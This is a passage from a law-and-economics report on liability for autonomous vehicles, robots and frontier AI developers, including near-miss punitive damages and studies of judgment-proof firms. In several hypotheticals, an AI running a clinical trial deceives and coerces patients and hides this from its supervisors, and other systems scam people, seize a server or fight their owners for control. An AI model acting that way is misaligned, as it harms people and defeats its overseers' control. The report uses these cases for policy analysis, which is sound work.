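| Strict liability | Negligence | 9 | 4 | 5 |

If drivers and the manufacturer are both strictly liable, the manufacturer's profit equals the gain to society. If drivers are liable only for negligence but the manufacturer is strictly liable, the manufacturer cannot sell the safer car without losing money. Strict liability for drivers and negligence for the manufacturer makes driverless cars too attractive. The manufacturer could sell them at a profit even if its care cost 8 cents a mile, although they would then cost society 10 cents a mile, compared with 9 cents for a human driver.

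The rules also affect how much the manufacturer invests in research. If it found a way to cut the remaining harm from 2 cents to 1 without spending more on care, its profit would rise by a cent under strict liability but would not change under negligence. De Chiara and colleagues find that negligence for both sides always leads to too little investment. Strict liability for both leads to the right amount, except when the improvement would attract new drivers who are willing to pay less. To sell to them, the manufacturer would have to lower its price for everyone, so it would capture only part of the benefit.

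De Chiara and colleagues describe negligence for drivers and strict liability for manufacturers as the usual US arrangement. That probably overstates the difference, because American product liability for a car's design is closer to negligence. The law may therefore be nearer to the case in the table's second row, where the safer car still sells but the reward for improving it is too small.

The model leaves out some important things, including the benefit to passengers of being able to read or sleep on the way. This is why it predicts that nobody would buy a driverless car if there were no liability at all. Many people would actually pay for the free time, so the disadvantage from liability is less likely to determine whether they buy one.

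The basic model also leaves out what victims can do to avoid accidents. Strict liability may make pedestrians less careful if they expect full compensation. De Chiara and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it is mature. They also note that people will travel too much in driverless cars if the manufacturer bears all the liability and does not charge by the mile. They propose that the user pay the state after an accident, in addition to the compensation the manufacturer pays the victim.

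### Drivers who relax around safer cars

The example assumed that a human driver always causes 10 cents of harm a mile. But drivers may become less careful when the cars around them are better at avoiding a crash. Di, Chen and Talley (2019) model this as a game with three levels in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. A lawmaker sets standards of care for drivers and for driverless cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how good to make its sensors, and drivers decide how careful to be when they meet each kind of car.

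In one model, a driver and the manufacturer of a driverless car split the loss from a crash according to how each side's care compares with its standard. If both have the same standard but the driverless car takes twice as much care, the manufacturer pays a third of the loss and the driver pays two-thirds. The model assumes that both can pay.

In the simulations, drivers take less care around driverless cars than around other human drivers. As the share of driverless cars grows from about 10% to 80%, the manufacturer buys better sensors and drivers take even less care. Crashes still become less common overall, but when the manufacturer gives ten times as much weight to the cost of sensors, crashes increase at first as its cars spread. A safer machine may therefore prevent fewer crashes than expected from its own record, because human drivers respond to it by taking less care.

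Di and colleagues also test a rule with a standard five times as high for driverless cars as for drivers. The manufacturer responds by making very safe cars, and drivers become careless. They warn that such a rule could hold back the technology early on. That is plausible, but the simulations do not test it, because they take the number of driverless cars as given. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the best rule would be stricter on drivers or the manufacturer once most cars are driverless. Cheaper sensors helped in every version tested, and Di and colleagues suggest subsidising their production. Unlike the 6-cent credit, which changes which car people choose, a sensor subsidy makes each driverless car safer.

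### Robots with a human operator

Many machines have a human operator who can misuse them, ignore their warnings or fail to maintain them. For such machines, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. Hay and Spier's rule has almost the same name, but this one depends on who was careless, not on whether the user can pay.

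The rule is meant for accidents caused by a robot's decisions, such as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. A court would struggle to decide whether the manufacturer should have discovered a better algorithm. Under this rule the court doesn't have to decide, because the manufacturer pays for the accident either way and can judge for itself which research is worthwhile.

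In the model, doubling the money spent on research halves the expected harm. Suppose a manufacturer that spends $10 million on research can expect its robots to do $40 million of harm, even with careful operators and victims. Spending $20 million would reduce the harm to $20 million, and spending $40 million would reduce it to $10 million. The best choice is $20 million, because research and harm then cost $40 million in total, compared with $50 million at either of the other two levels. A manufacturer that pays for all the harm will choose that amount. If it paid for none, it would have no reason to do safety research unless customers demanded it.

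Careful operators pay no damages, so they would use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to prevent this by charging for each mile or operation. Potential victims may still expose themselves to robots too often, since they usually have no contract with the manufacturer. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to install recorders, because they would not have to pay if they could prove that the operator was careless.

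Guerra and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that the efficiency of their rule does not depend on the operator's assets. Their model assumes that a careless operator pays for the whole loss, but an operator with few assets may be unable to, and so has less reason to be careful. If a careless operator cannot pay, the manufacturer still owes nothing, and the victim is not compensated. Hay and Spier's rule would cover that shortfall.

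The model also leaves out people who do the same job without a robot. If careful human surgeons or drivers pay nothing for unavoidable accidents while robot manufacturers pay for all of them, this is close to the combination that stops the safer car from selling in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a future in which every car is driverless and every accident involves two cars. He concludes that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would not make these cars any safer than no liability.

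Suppose two cars collide and each owner suffers $25,000 of harm. With no liability, each owner bears that loss. If each is strictly liable to the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each still loses $25,000. Making the manufacturers liable doesn't change this, because they recover the compensation they pay the owners by charging them a fee for every mile.

This affects which cars people buy. In Shavell's example, a person can spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car, which reduces their expected accidents from 0.15 to 0.125. At $50,000 an accident, the safer car saves society $1,250 but saves the buyer only $625, with or without strict liability, so the buyer chooses the less safe car.

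Shavell's solution is for each side to pay damages to the state. Each owner bears their own $25,000 loss and also pays, directly or through the manufacturer's fee, for the $25,000 of harm to the other owner. A buyer therefore saves the full $1,250 by choosing the safer car and pays the full accident cost of any extra miles. A fault rule for manufacturers would also lead to safe cars, but people would travel too much, as is usual under negligence.

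The argument depends on both sides being at risk of harm. But a cyclist bears nearly all the harm from a collision with a driverless car, so ordinary strict liability makes a large difference to the company. Shavell accepts that where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness may work tolerably well.

Victims would have to rely on their own insurance for compensation, which Shavell considers cheaper than lawsuits. A more serious problem is that both sides would gain by hiding the accident, since together they would avoid paying the state $50,000. Shavell thinks driverless cars are a good place to try the rule because they record their crashes automatically. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have no reason to sue, and they would rather have the money go to victims.

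The rule does not solve the problem of drivers who underpay. Shavell suggests that it could also apply to human drivers, but his model puts no limit on anyone's assets. A driver who can pay a victim only 4 of the 10 cents in the earlier example could not pay the state more than that. The state would need to require more insurance or collect from someone else.

### Which cars a new rule should cover

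Two legal proposals would compensate crash victims with money from carmakers, but they cover different cars. *The Deterrence Case for Comprehensive Automaker Enterprise Liability* (Logue, 2019) proposes making carmakers responsible for crashes involving any of their cars, including those with human drivers. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes making manufacturers responsible for injuries from highly automated vehicles, even if the vehicle had no defect.

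The two proposals have very different effects while people and machines share the road. Under Logue's, the manufacturer of the human-driven car would have to recover all 10 cents of harm from its customers. Driving would cost 70 cents a mile against 65 for the machine, so people would switch. Under Abraham and Rabin's, the machine would still cost 65 cents and the human driver 64. Their rule would be simpler for victims than proving a defect, but by itself it would not remove the human driver's cost advantage. It could even increase that advantage if the company behind the machine currently avoids paying for some crashes because victims cannot prove a defect.

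Shavell's objection applies to both proposals, because each would compensate the people in two cars that collide, giving them less reason to pay for safety. Under Logue's proposal, if the manufacturer paid for every crash and charged all its customers the same, drivers would also lose whatever reason liability now gives them to be careful, and safe drivers would subsidise dangerous ones. To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to set its charges as insurers do, according to each driver's mileage and record.

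A manufacturer also can't raise the price of cars it has already sold. Unless the law let it bill the owners, older cars would keep their 6-cent advantage until they wore out. Requiring every driver to carry enough insurance for serious injuries would affect those cars immediately, though it would give manufacturers less reason to improve the next model.

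## Arguments about harms larger than a developer's assets

Insurers can cover a $5 million injury, so the law can make drivers pay for serious crashes by requiring them to buy enough insurance. But a disaster caused by an AI system could cost more than its developer and any private insurer could pay combined.

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $500 billion, all of which a court could seize. Each year, its models have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer cannot lose more than $500 billion, so it expects to pay at most $0.5 billion a year, or 5% of the expected harm.

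A safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $0.25 billion. If the measure cost $1 billion a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost.

Negligence can give a judgment-proof firm more reason to take care than strict liability does, and Ramakrishnan argues that it would do so for AI developers. In one example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and it chooses between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from those figures:

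| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme instead. That is right for the advanced programme if courts accept it as careful enough, because the developer would then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But negligence would not lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, because it costs $200 million, and a developer that chose the basic programme would expect to pay only $60 million even if it lost every case.

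Ramakrishnan also argues that, under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following the best safety practices would protect the firm from ruin. Strict liability takes that argument away from the lawyers and leaves more decisions to businesspeople and programmers.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster while they can still pay. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, who sue. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, or $2 billion in expected harm. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the patients as punitive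 damages, adding $20 million to each patient's $100,000.

The $500 billion developer expects to pay $9.5 billion a year less than the harm it risks. If related near misses happen once in 20 years, each has to cost it $190 billion to make up the difference. The rarer they are, the larger each award has to be:

| Near misses | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
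| Once in 10 years | $95bn | $95bn | $9.5bn |
| Once in 20 years | $190bn | $190bn | $9.5bn |
| Once in 50 years | $475bn | $475bn | $9.5bn |
| Once in 100 years | $950bn | $500bn | $5bn |
| Once in 200 years | $1,900bn | $500bn | $2.5bn |

The remedy falls short when near misses happen less than about once every 53 years, because the award then exceeds the developer's assets. If they happened once every 100 years, the developer would still expect to pay ten times as much for near misses as for the disaster. But it would have no reason to care whether the disaster would cost $10 trillion or $20 trillion, since a near miss would bankrupt it either way.

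Weil sets out how to divide the bill among victims in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. EP is 1 if halving the injury would halve the risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

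Suppose the clinical trial system also made simple arithmetic errors in doses, causing another $10 million of harm to other patients. Deception has an EP of 1 and the arithmetic errors have an EP of 0.2, so EA is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the other patients would share about $0.33 billion. The developer therefore has the most to gain from preventing deception, the kind of failure that could lead to a catastrophe.

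Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil suggests that perhaps not all punitive damages should go to the plaintiffs.

### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed charging extra for near misses, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Many things have to go wrong in the scenario, so he expects many incidents in which only some of them do. If owners had to pay more for closer misses, their efforts to avoid them would also make the worst case less likely.

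Hanson would apply strict liability, require insurance and set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum and F is a multiplier greater than 1. The exponent k is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control or stole property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

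Hanson does not set values for M and F. If M is $10 million and F is 4, the owner would owe $20 million for an incident that did $10 million of harm and met none of the conditions, $1.28 billion if it met three, and about $1.3 trillion if it met all eight.

The formula spares the jury from estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but Weil objected in the AXRP interview that it is fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree. With F at 4, deciding whether a system was really "improving itself" would change the award fourfold. Weil would accept a fixed formula in a statute if it tracked the risk well and juries could estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone has such a formula yet.

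### Legal limits on punitive awards

Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most cases of harm from AI. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory ones. Weil reports that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples, though some precedents allow them. The punitive award in his clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. If a near miss did $100 million of harm, a $190 billion award would be 1,900 times the compensation.

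Weil replies that the best reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can happen even when a developer was neither malicious nor reckless. State courts could stop requiring malice or recklessness, but he told AXRP that they probably won't. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar case for basing punitive damages on deterrence decades ago, and courts did not follow it.

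A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, because it would give companies fair notice of what they might have to pay. That is far from certain, since a state cannot override a limit in the federal Constitution. Weil concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes that serious public demand for action on AI would make liability look moderate compared with a ban or a pause.

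### Estimating the risk in court

The jury would have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that did not happen. Weil suggests that experts test the model for each route to catastrophe they can identify. Some tests would estimate the chance that the model is able to follow the route, and others the chance that it would follow the route if able. Adding up the expected harm across the tested routes gives a minimum for N, because there may be routes that nobody tested.

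Weil argues that regulators face the same problem earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. But his proposal requires the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when deciding to train or deploy the model. The failure counts only as evidence of what the developer should have known, so it gives the jury less of an advantage over a regulator than it first seems to.

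He also told AXRP that juries' estimates of risk need not be accurate, as long as they are not consistently too high or too low. A developer's limited assets weaken that reply. Suppose nine juries in ten see no risk of disaster, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100 a year. Their average estimate, 1 in 1,000, is correct. But with a near miss every 20 years, the tenth jury would award about $1.9 trillion, and the developer could pay only $500 billion. Its average payment per near miss would be $50 billion instead of the $190 billion needed. High awards cannot fully make up for low ones when the developer cannot pay them in full.

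Another difficulty is that, in almost every state, damages for a death leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Weil points out that this rule, taken literally, would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because nobody would have medical bills and no relatives would survive to lose support. He doesn't expect courts to go that far, but the rule would lead them to undervalue any disaster whose main harm is deaths. Correcting the rule would probably take legislation.

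### Disasters without warning

Weil's remedy works only if developers expect near misses. He accepts that this is a serious limit, but he sees no strong reason to think near misses are unlikely. There need not be many. Ideally, the threat of punitive damages would make developers so careful that courts never had to award them.

Weil gave two reasons on AXRP to expect some warnings. A misaligned system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend), like the system running the clinical trial, might care only about a narrow task and not mind if people later found out what it had done. Another might try to gain power and fail. For example, it might scam people for money and take over a server before its operators shut it down. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried about a more capable system that would either behave well or do great harm without getting caught. Weil agreed that such a disaster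 might give no warning, and that other policies would have to deal with it.

Weil suggests that a near miss needs to be very likely to come before a catastrophe. The $500 billion example shows that this is not enough. If near misses happen once in 100 years and the disaster once in 1,000, there is a 91% chance that a near miss comes first. The developer would still expect to pay far too little, because the one award could not exceed its assets. Near misses have to be frequent enough that the developer can pay the necessary sum each time, and nobody knows how frequent they would be.

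Damages awards also cannot address some risks. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil notes that AI companies might move to countries with weaker rules, where judgments could be hard to enforce. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Other harms are too indirect to sue over. If one developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading company then cuts corners to stay ahead, someone harmed by the leading company's model could not realistically sue the developer that published.

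### Preventing the near miss but not the disaster

Developers might prevent small incidents without reducing the large risk. A content filter could stop a model from defrauding customers without changing whatever causes it to attempt fraud. If a developer had to pay a flat $190 billion for every near miss, it could save $9.5 billion a year by eliminating near misses, even if the large risk stayed the same.

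Weil's formula is meant to prevent this by dividing the whole expected cost of disaster among the near misses that occur. If the $500 billion developer halved the frequency of near misses to one every 40 years without making the disaster less likely, each award would double to $380 billion and the developer would save nothing. Reducing the risk of disaster would lower its payments even if the number of small incidents stayed the same. Weil acknowledges that the protection disappears if a developer can eliminate the small incidents.

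In practice it would start to weaken well before that. If the developer cut near misses from one every 20 years to one every 100, each award would have to be $950 billion. The developer could pay only $500 billion, so its expected payments would fall from $9.5 billion a year to $5 billion, even though the world would be no safer. The ratio EP / EA would not solve this, because it changes how victims share the bill, not how much the developer can pay.

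### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan's 2026 article describes a problem with both ordinary damages and near-miss awards. If a company tests its product and finds evidence that the product causes harm, a plaintiff can use that evidence to prove causation. The tests also show that the company knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. A company that cared only about profit might therefore prefer not to test.

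This happens in other industries too, but regulators can often require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because developers have most of the expertise on risks that nobody yet understands well, including the risk that AI systems will escape human control.

Strict liability would not remove the problem. A company's knowledge of a danger would still matter for punitive damages, and evidence of causation would become more damaging, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model or keep it on its own servers. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used, whereas the developer's servers could have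 kept records. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Under a negligence rule, a jury might at least hold that choice against the developer.

Testing can also help a defendant. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, they alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. The case shows how a lawsuit can make a company's safety work public, and how the prospect of one can give a company a reason to do that work. Ramakrishnan's argument relies mainly on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, and includes no measurement of how liability has changed testing at AI companies. It gives good reason to expect some loss of information, but how much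 is unknown.

Near-miss damages would give developers a much stronger reason to hide incidents, since hiding one could save $190 billion. If half of all near misses stayed hidden, each award would have to double to $380 billion, and if three-quarters did, each award would have to exceed the developer's assets. Weil's version still partly addresses deliberate ignorance, because the jury would consider what the developer should have known as well as what it knew.

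Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing ruin may take more risks, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose the $500 billion developer expects to lose a $450 billion lawsuit. It then has $50 billion left to lose, so its expected cost from a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of disaster falls from $500 million a year to $50 million. Rushing out a more powerful model might earn enough to save the company. A very large near-miss award could encourage this kind of risk-taking while the case was still in court.

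Legislatures could give developers a financial reason to look for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose that harm, or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such evaluators, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Directors could never pay for a $10 trillion disaster either, but their own money would be at stake as well as the shareholders'. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough.

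### Owners' lives, reputation and regulation

The people who run an AI company could themselves die in the worst disasters, but Weil told AXRP that this still leaves them with far too little at stake. In his example, a company has a 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, about the figure that US regulators use, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. The expected loss is therefore $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, but an owner who counted only their own life at the same rate would put the expected loss at $10.

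Most people care about more lives than their own, so the true gap is smaller. Peter McCluskey, in a reply to Hanson also called *Foom Liability* (2023), is not very worried that a company like DeepMind would train a system it thought had a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worries more about a less responsible company that wrongly believes its system is safe. Neither fear of death nor the prospect of damages restrains people who don't expect a disaster. McCluskey hopes such a company would still respond to penalties for medium-sized accidents. He and Weil both favour compulsory insurance, partly because the insurer would make its own estimate of the risk. Even so, McCluskey guesses liability would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive.

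Fear for their own lives also gives owners little reason to prevent a disaster they would probably survive, such as a cyberattack that causes $10 trillion in damage.

Reputation probably matters more for smaller incidents. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who writes that several studies found reputational harm from litigation deters companies better than the money they lose. Fitzpatrick's sources include research on corporate fraud, which a company can often survive. A developer bankrupted by a disaster would have no business left for a bad reputation to damage. Customers and investors might still punish a company for near misses, which would give it a reason to prevent them but also to hide them.

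Regulation can require precautions even from developers who could not pay for a disaster. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much to rely on it, although both think that nobody yet understands the risks well. Weil argues that no regulator could therefore write rules that would make these systems safe, so the law should make developers pay for harm and let them work out what to do. He would accept some rules as long as they did not block lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues that liability itself discourages developers from learning about the risks, so the law must require them to investigate and must give independent parties the power to check. In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but has since concluded that dangerous capabilities are emerging.

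Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about disasters that would come without warning or cost far more than the developer is worth, because a safety requirement can take effect before anyone is hurt. But regulation needs penalties large enough to influence developers. California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that it caps financial penalties at $1 million. That is 0.0002% of what the developer in the example is worth.

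## Field studies of drivers and firms that could not pay in full

Most American states require car owners to carry at least $25,000 of liability cover for each person they injure and $50,000 for each crash. California doubled its minimum to $30,000 per person in 2025, and the highest state minimums are about $50,000. Many drivers buy more, but the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, put the average economic cost of a death in a 2019 crash at about $1.6 million, or $11.3 million including lost quality of life. A $25,000 policy would cover less than 2% of the first figure and about 0.2% of the second.

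The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about 15% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023. It bases its estimates on the number of injury claims involving uninsured drivers compared with the number involving insured ones. If uninsured drivers crash more often, this method overstates their share of drivers, but the share of injuries matters more to people who might be hit, such as cyclists. Rates also vary by state, ranging in 1997 from 4% in Maine to 30% in Colorado and South Carolina.

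Victims could in principle collect the rest from the driver, but Tom Baker found that they rarely try when he interviewed Connecticut injury lawyers for *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law in Action* (2001). The lawyers call money from a defendant's own pocket "blood money", and usually settle for what the insurer will pay unless the defendant did something especially bad, such as driving drunk. Baker interviewed lawyers in only one state and did not count judgments, but lawyers elsewhere have similar legal reasons to stop at the policy limit. Stephen Gilles explains in *The Judgment-Proof Society* (2006) that state and federal rules protect retirement savings, most wages and often much of a home's value from victims' claims. Bankruptcy can usually cancel what remains of a debt for ordinary carelessness.

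The $5 million crash at the start of the report is therefore a realistic example of what a driver would pay for a catastrophic injury. It is harder to find the average share of harm that drivers leave unpaid across all crashes. That share determines how underpriced human driving is.

### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that making drivers buy insurance increased traffic deaths. If drivers who cannot pay are careless for that reason, we might expect the requirement to save lives. The study used records from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for 1970 to 1998, when most states made insurance compulsory. It compared states before and after the change with states that had not changed.

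The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. States that checked for insurance when a car was registered cut it by a further 1.7 points. Using only the change in uninsured driving that the laws caused, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point of drivers who went from uninsured to insured. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else bears the loss.

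The estimate has a serious weakness. If it is right, a 2.4-point fall in uninsured driving should have raised deaths by nearly 5%, but when Cohen and Dehejia looked directly at deaths after the laws passed, they found no clear change. Their explanation is that people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid being caught, which hid the extra deaths among the newly insured. They may be right, but nobody observed the two groups separately. When they looked only at the four years around each law, the estimate had the same sign but was no longer statistically significant.

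The result is also slightly surprising in theory. A driver with nothing to lose would not pay damages even without insurance, so a policy should not make that driver less careful. The newly insured drivers must have had something to lose before, perhaps some savings or part of their wages.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which crash victims claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. They compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but did not limit lawsuits, and estimate that the limits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether there was any effect, partly because most states introduced no-fault and compulsory insurance together. If the estimate is right, liability affects how people drive, even though drivers also risk being hurt themselves.

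Raising the minimum would reduce human drivers' price advantage over driverless cars, but it might also make them drive worse. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where the required minimum had gone up. This is only an association, since states may raise their minimums for reasons that also affect deaths, but it is in the same direction as Cohen and Dehejia's estimate.

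### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas ran something close to an experiment on firms that could not pay. A producer is supposed to plug a well that runs dry. If the producer goes bankrupt, the state is left with an orphan well, which can leak into drinking water. The online appendix to Boomhower's study, described below, puts the average damage at roughly $120,000 per orphan well, nearly all from the risk to groundwater. A fifth of Texas producers had yearly revenue below $27,000.

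In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank that pays the state if the producer leaves wells unplugged. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state had assigned each firm's renewal month long before. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, therefore compared firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

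Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

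Safety also improved at working wells, where violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, small drillers improved noticeably while large ones hardly changed. Insurers priced bonds partly on a firm's safety record, which gave small firms a reason to improve theirs before renewal.

The evidence on blowouts, where a well erupts out of control, is weaker than the evidence on exits and orphan wells. Blowouts fell by 69% across Texas, but Boomhower could not reliably match many of them to particular firms, so the figure compares the whole state before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a control reduces the estimated drop to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to nearly 100%. Louisiana saw no similar wave of exits in 2002, so a national slump is unlikely to explain the exits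 in Texas.

Some of the firms that left may have been doing more good than harm. Insurance premiums have to cover the insurer's own costs as well as the expected damage, and a firm that must put up cash can't use that money elsewhere. Boomhower's evidence that production moved to cleaner firms makes this less worrying, but it doesn't show that each closure was worthwhile.

A bond requirement also has to keep up with the cost of the damage. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the average bond on federal land was worth $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than ten years earlier. Texas paid about $14,300 to plug and clean up a well, according to Boomhower's figures. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside in the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas covered less than 2% of a projected cleanup bill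 of $151 billion.

### Private insurance for fuel tanks

Petrol stations keep their fuel in underground tanks, which rust and leak. Cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station is worth. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners to have $1 million of cover from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner about the same small fee, typically $100 a tank per year, regardless of the tank's age or history of leaks.

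By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the switch:

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
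|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. They fell most in Michigan, probably because of how private insurers set their prices. One major insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but would save its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted to the time of purchase. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

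Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. This assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had more room to fall. If its rate without the switch had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch would have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

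Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, although a reported leak added 10% to 20%. Failing to report carried a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited about a third of Michigan's tanks every year, and a buyer would normally test the soil before taking over a site. Better insurance pricing did not drive more stations out of business either, since the share of sites that closed was almost the same in Michigan and Illinois. The study can't rule out the effect of some other change specific to Michigan, because only one state switched.

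Every owner in the study was insured against the same kinds of harm throughout. The study compares a flat price with a price based on risk, so it does not test whether insurance is better than none. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), addresses that question and argues that insurance can work where fines do not, because a small tank owner can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

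### Companies that can walk away from a subsidiary

A rich company can be judgment-proof in practice if it does its dangerous work through a subsidiary with few assets. The Supreme Court made this easier in 1998 with *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about the federal Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some regional appeals courts had been holding parent companies liable whenever they controlled, or could have controlled, a subsidiary that couldn't pay. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself or abused the separation between the two companies.

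In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where courts already followed a narrow rule. About half the plants were in each group. Many parent companies owned plants in both groups, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same owner. They could also compare plants that used the same chemicals.

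Plants whose parent companies gained protection from liability put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They did not produce more or hire more people, but they became 15% to 17% less likely to cut pollution by changing their equipment or processes. The increase in waste came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the court heard the case.

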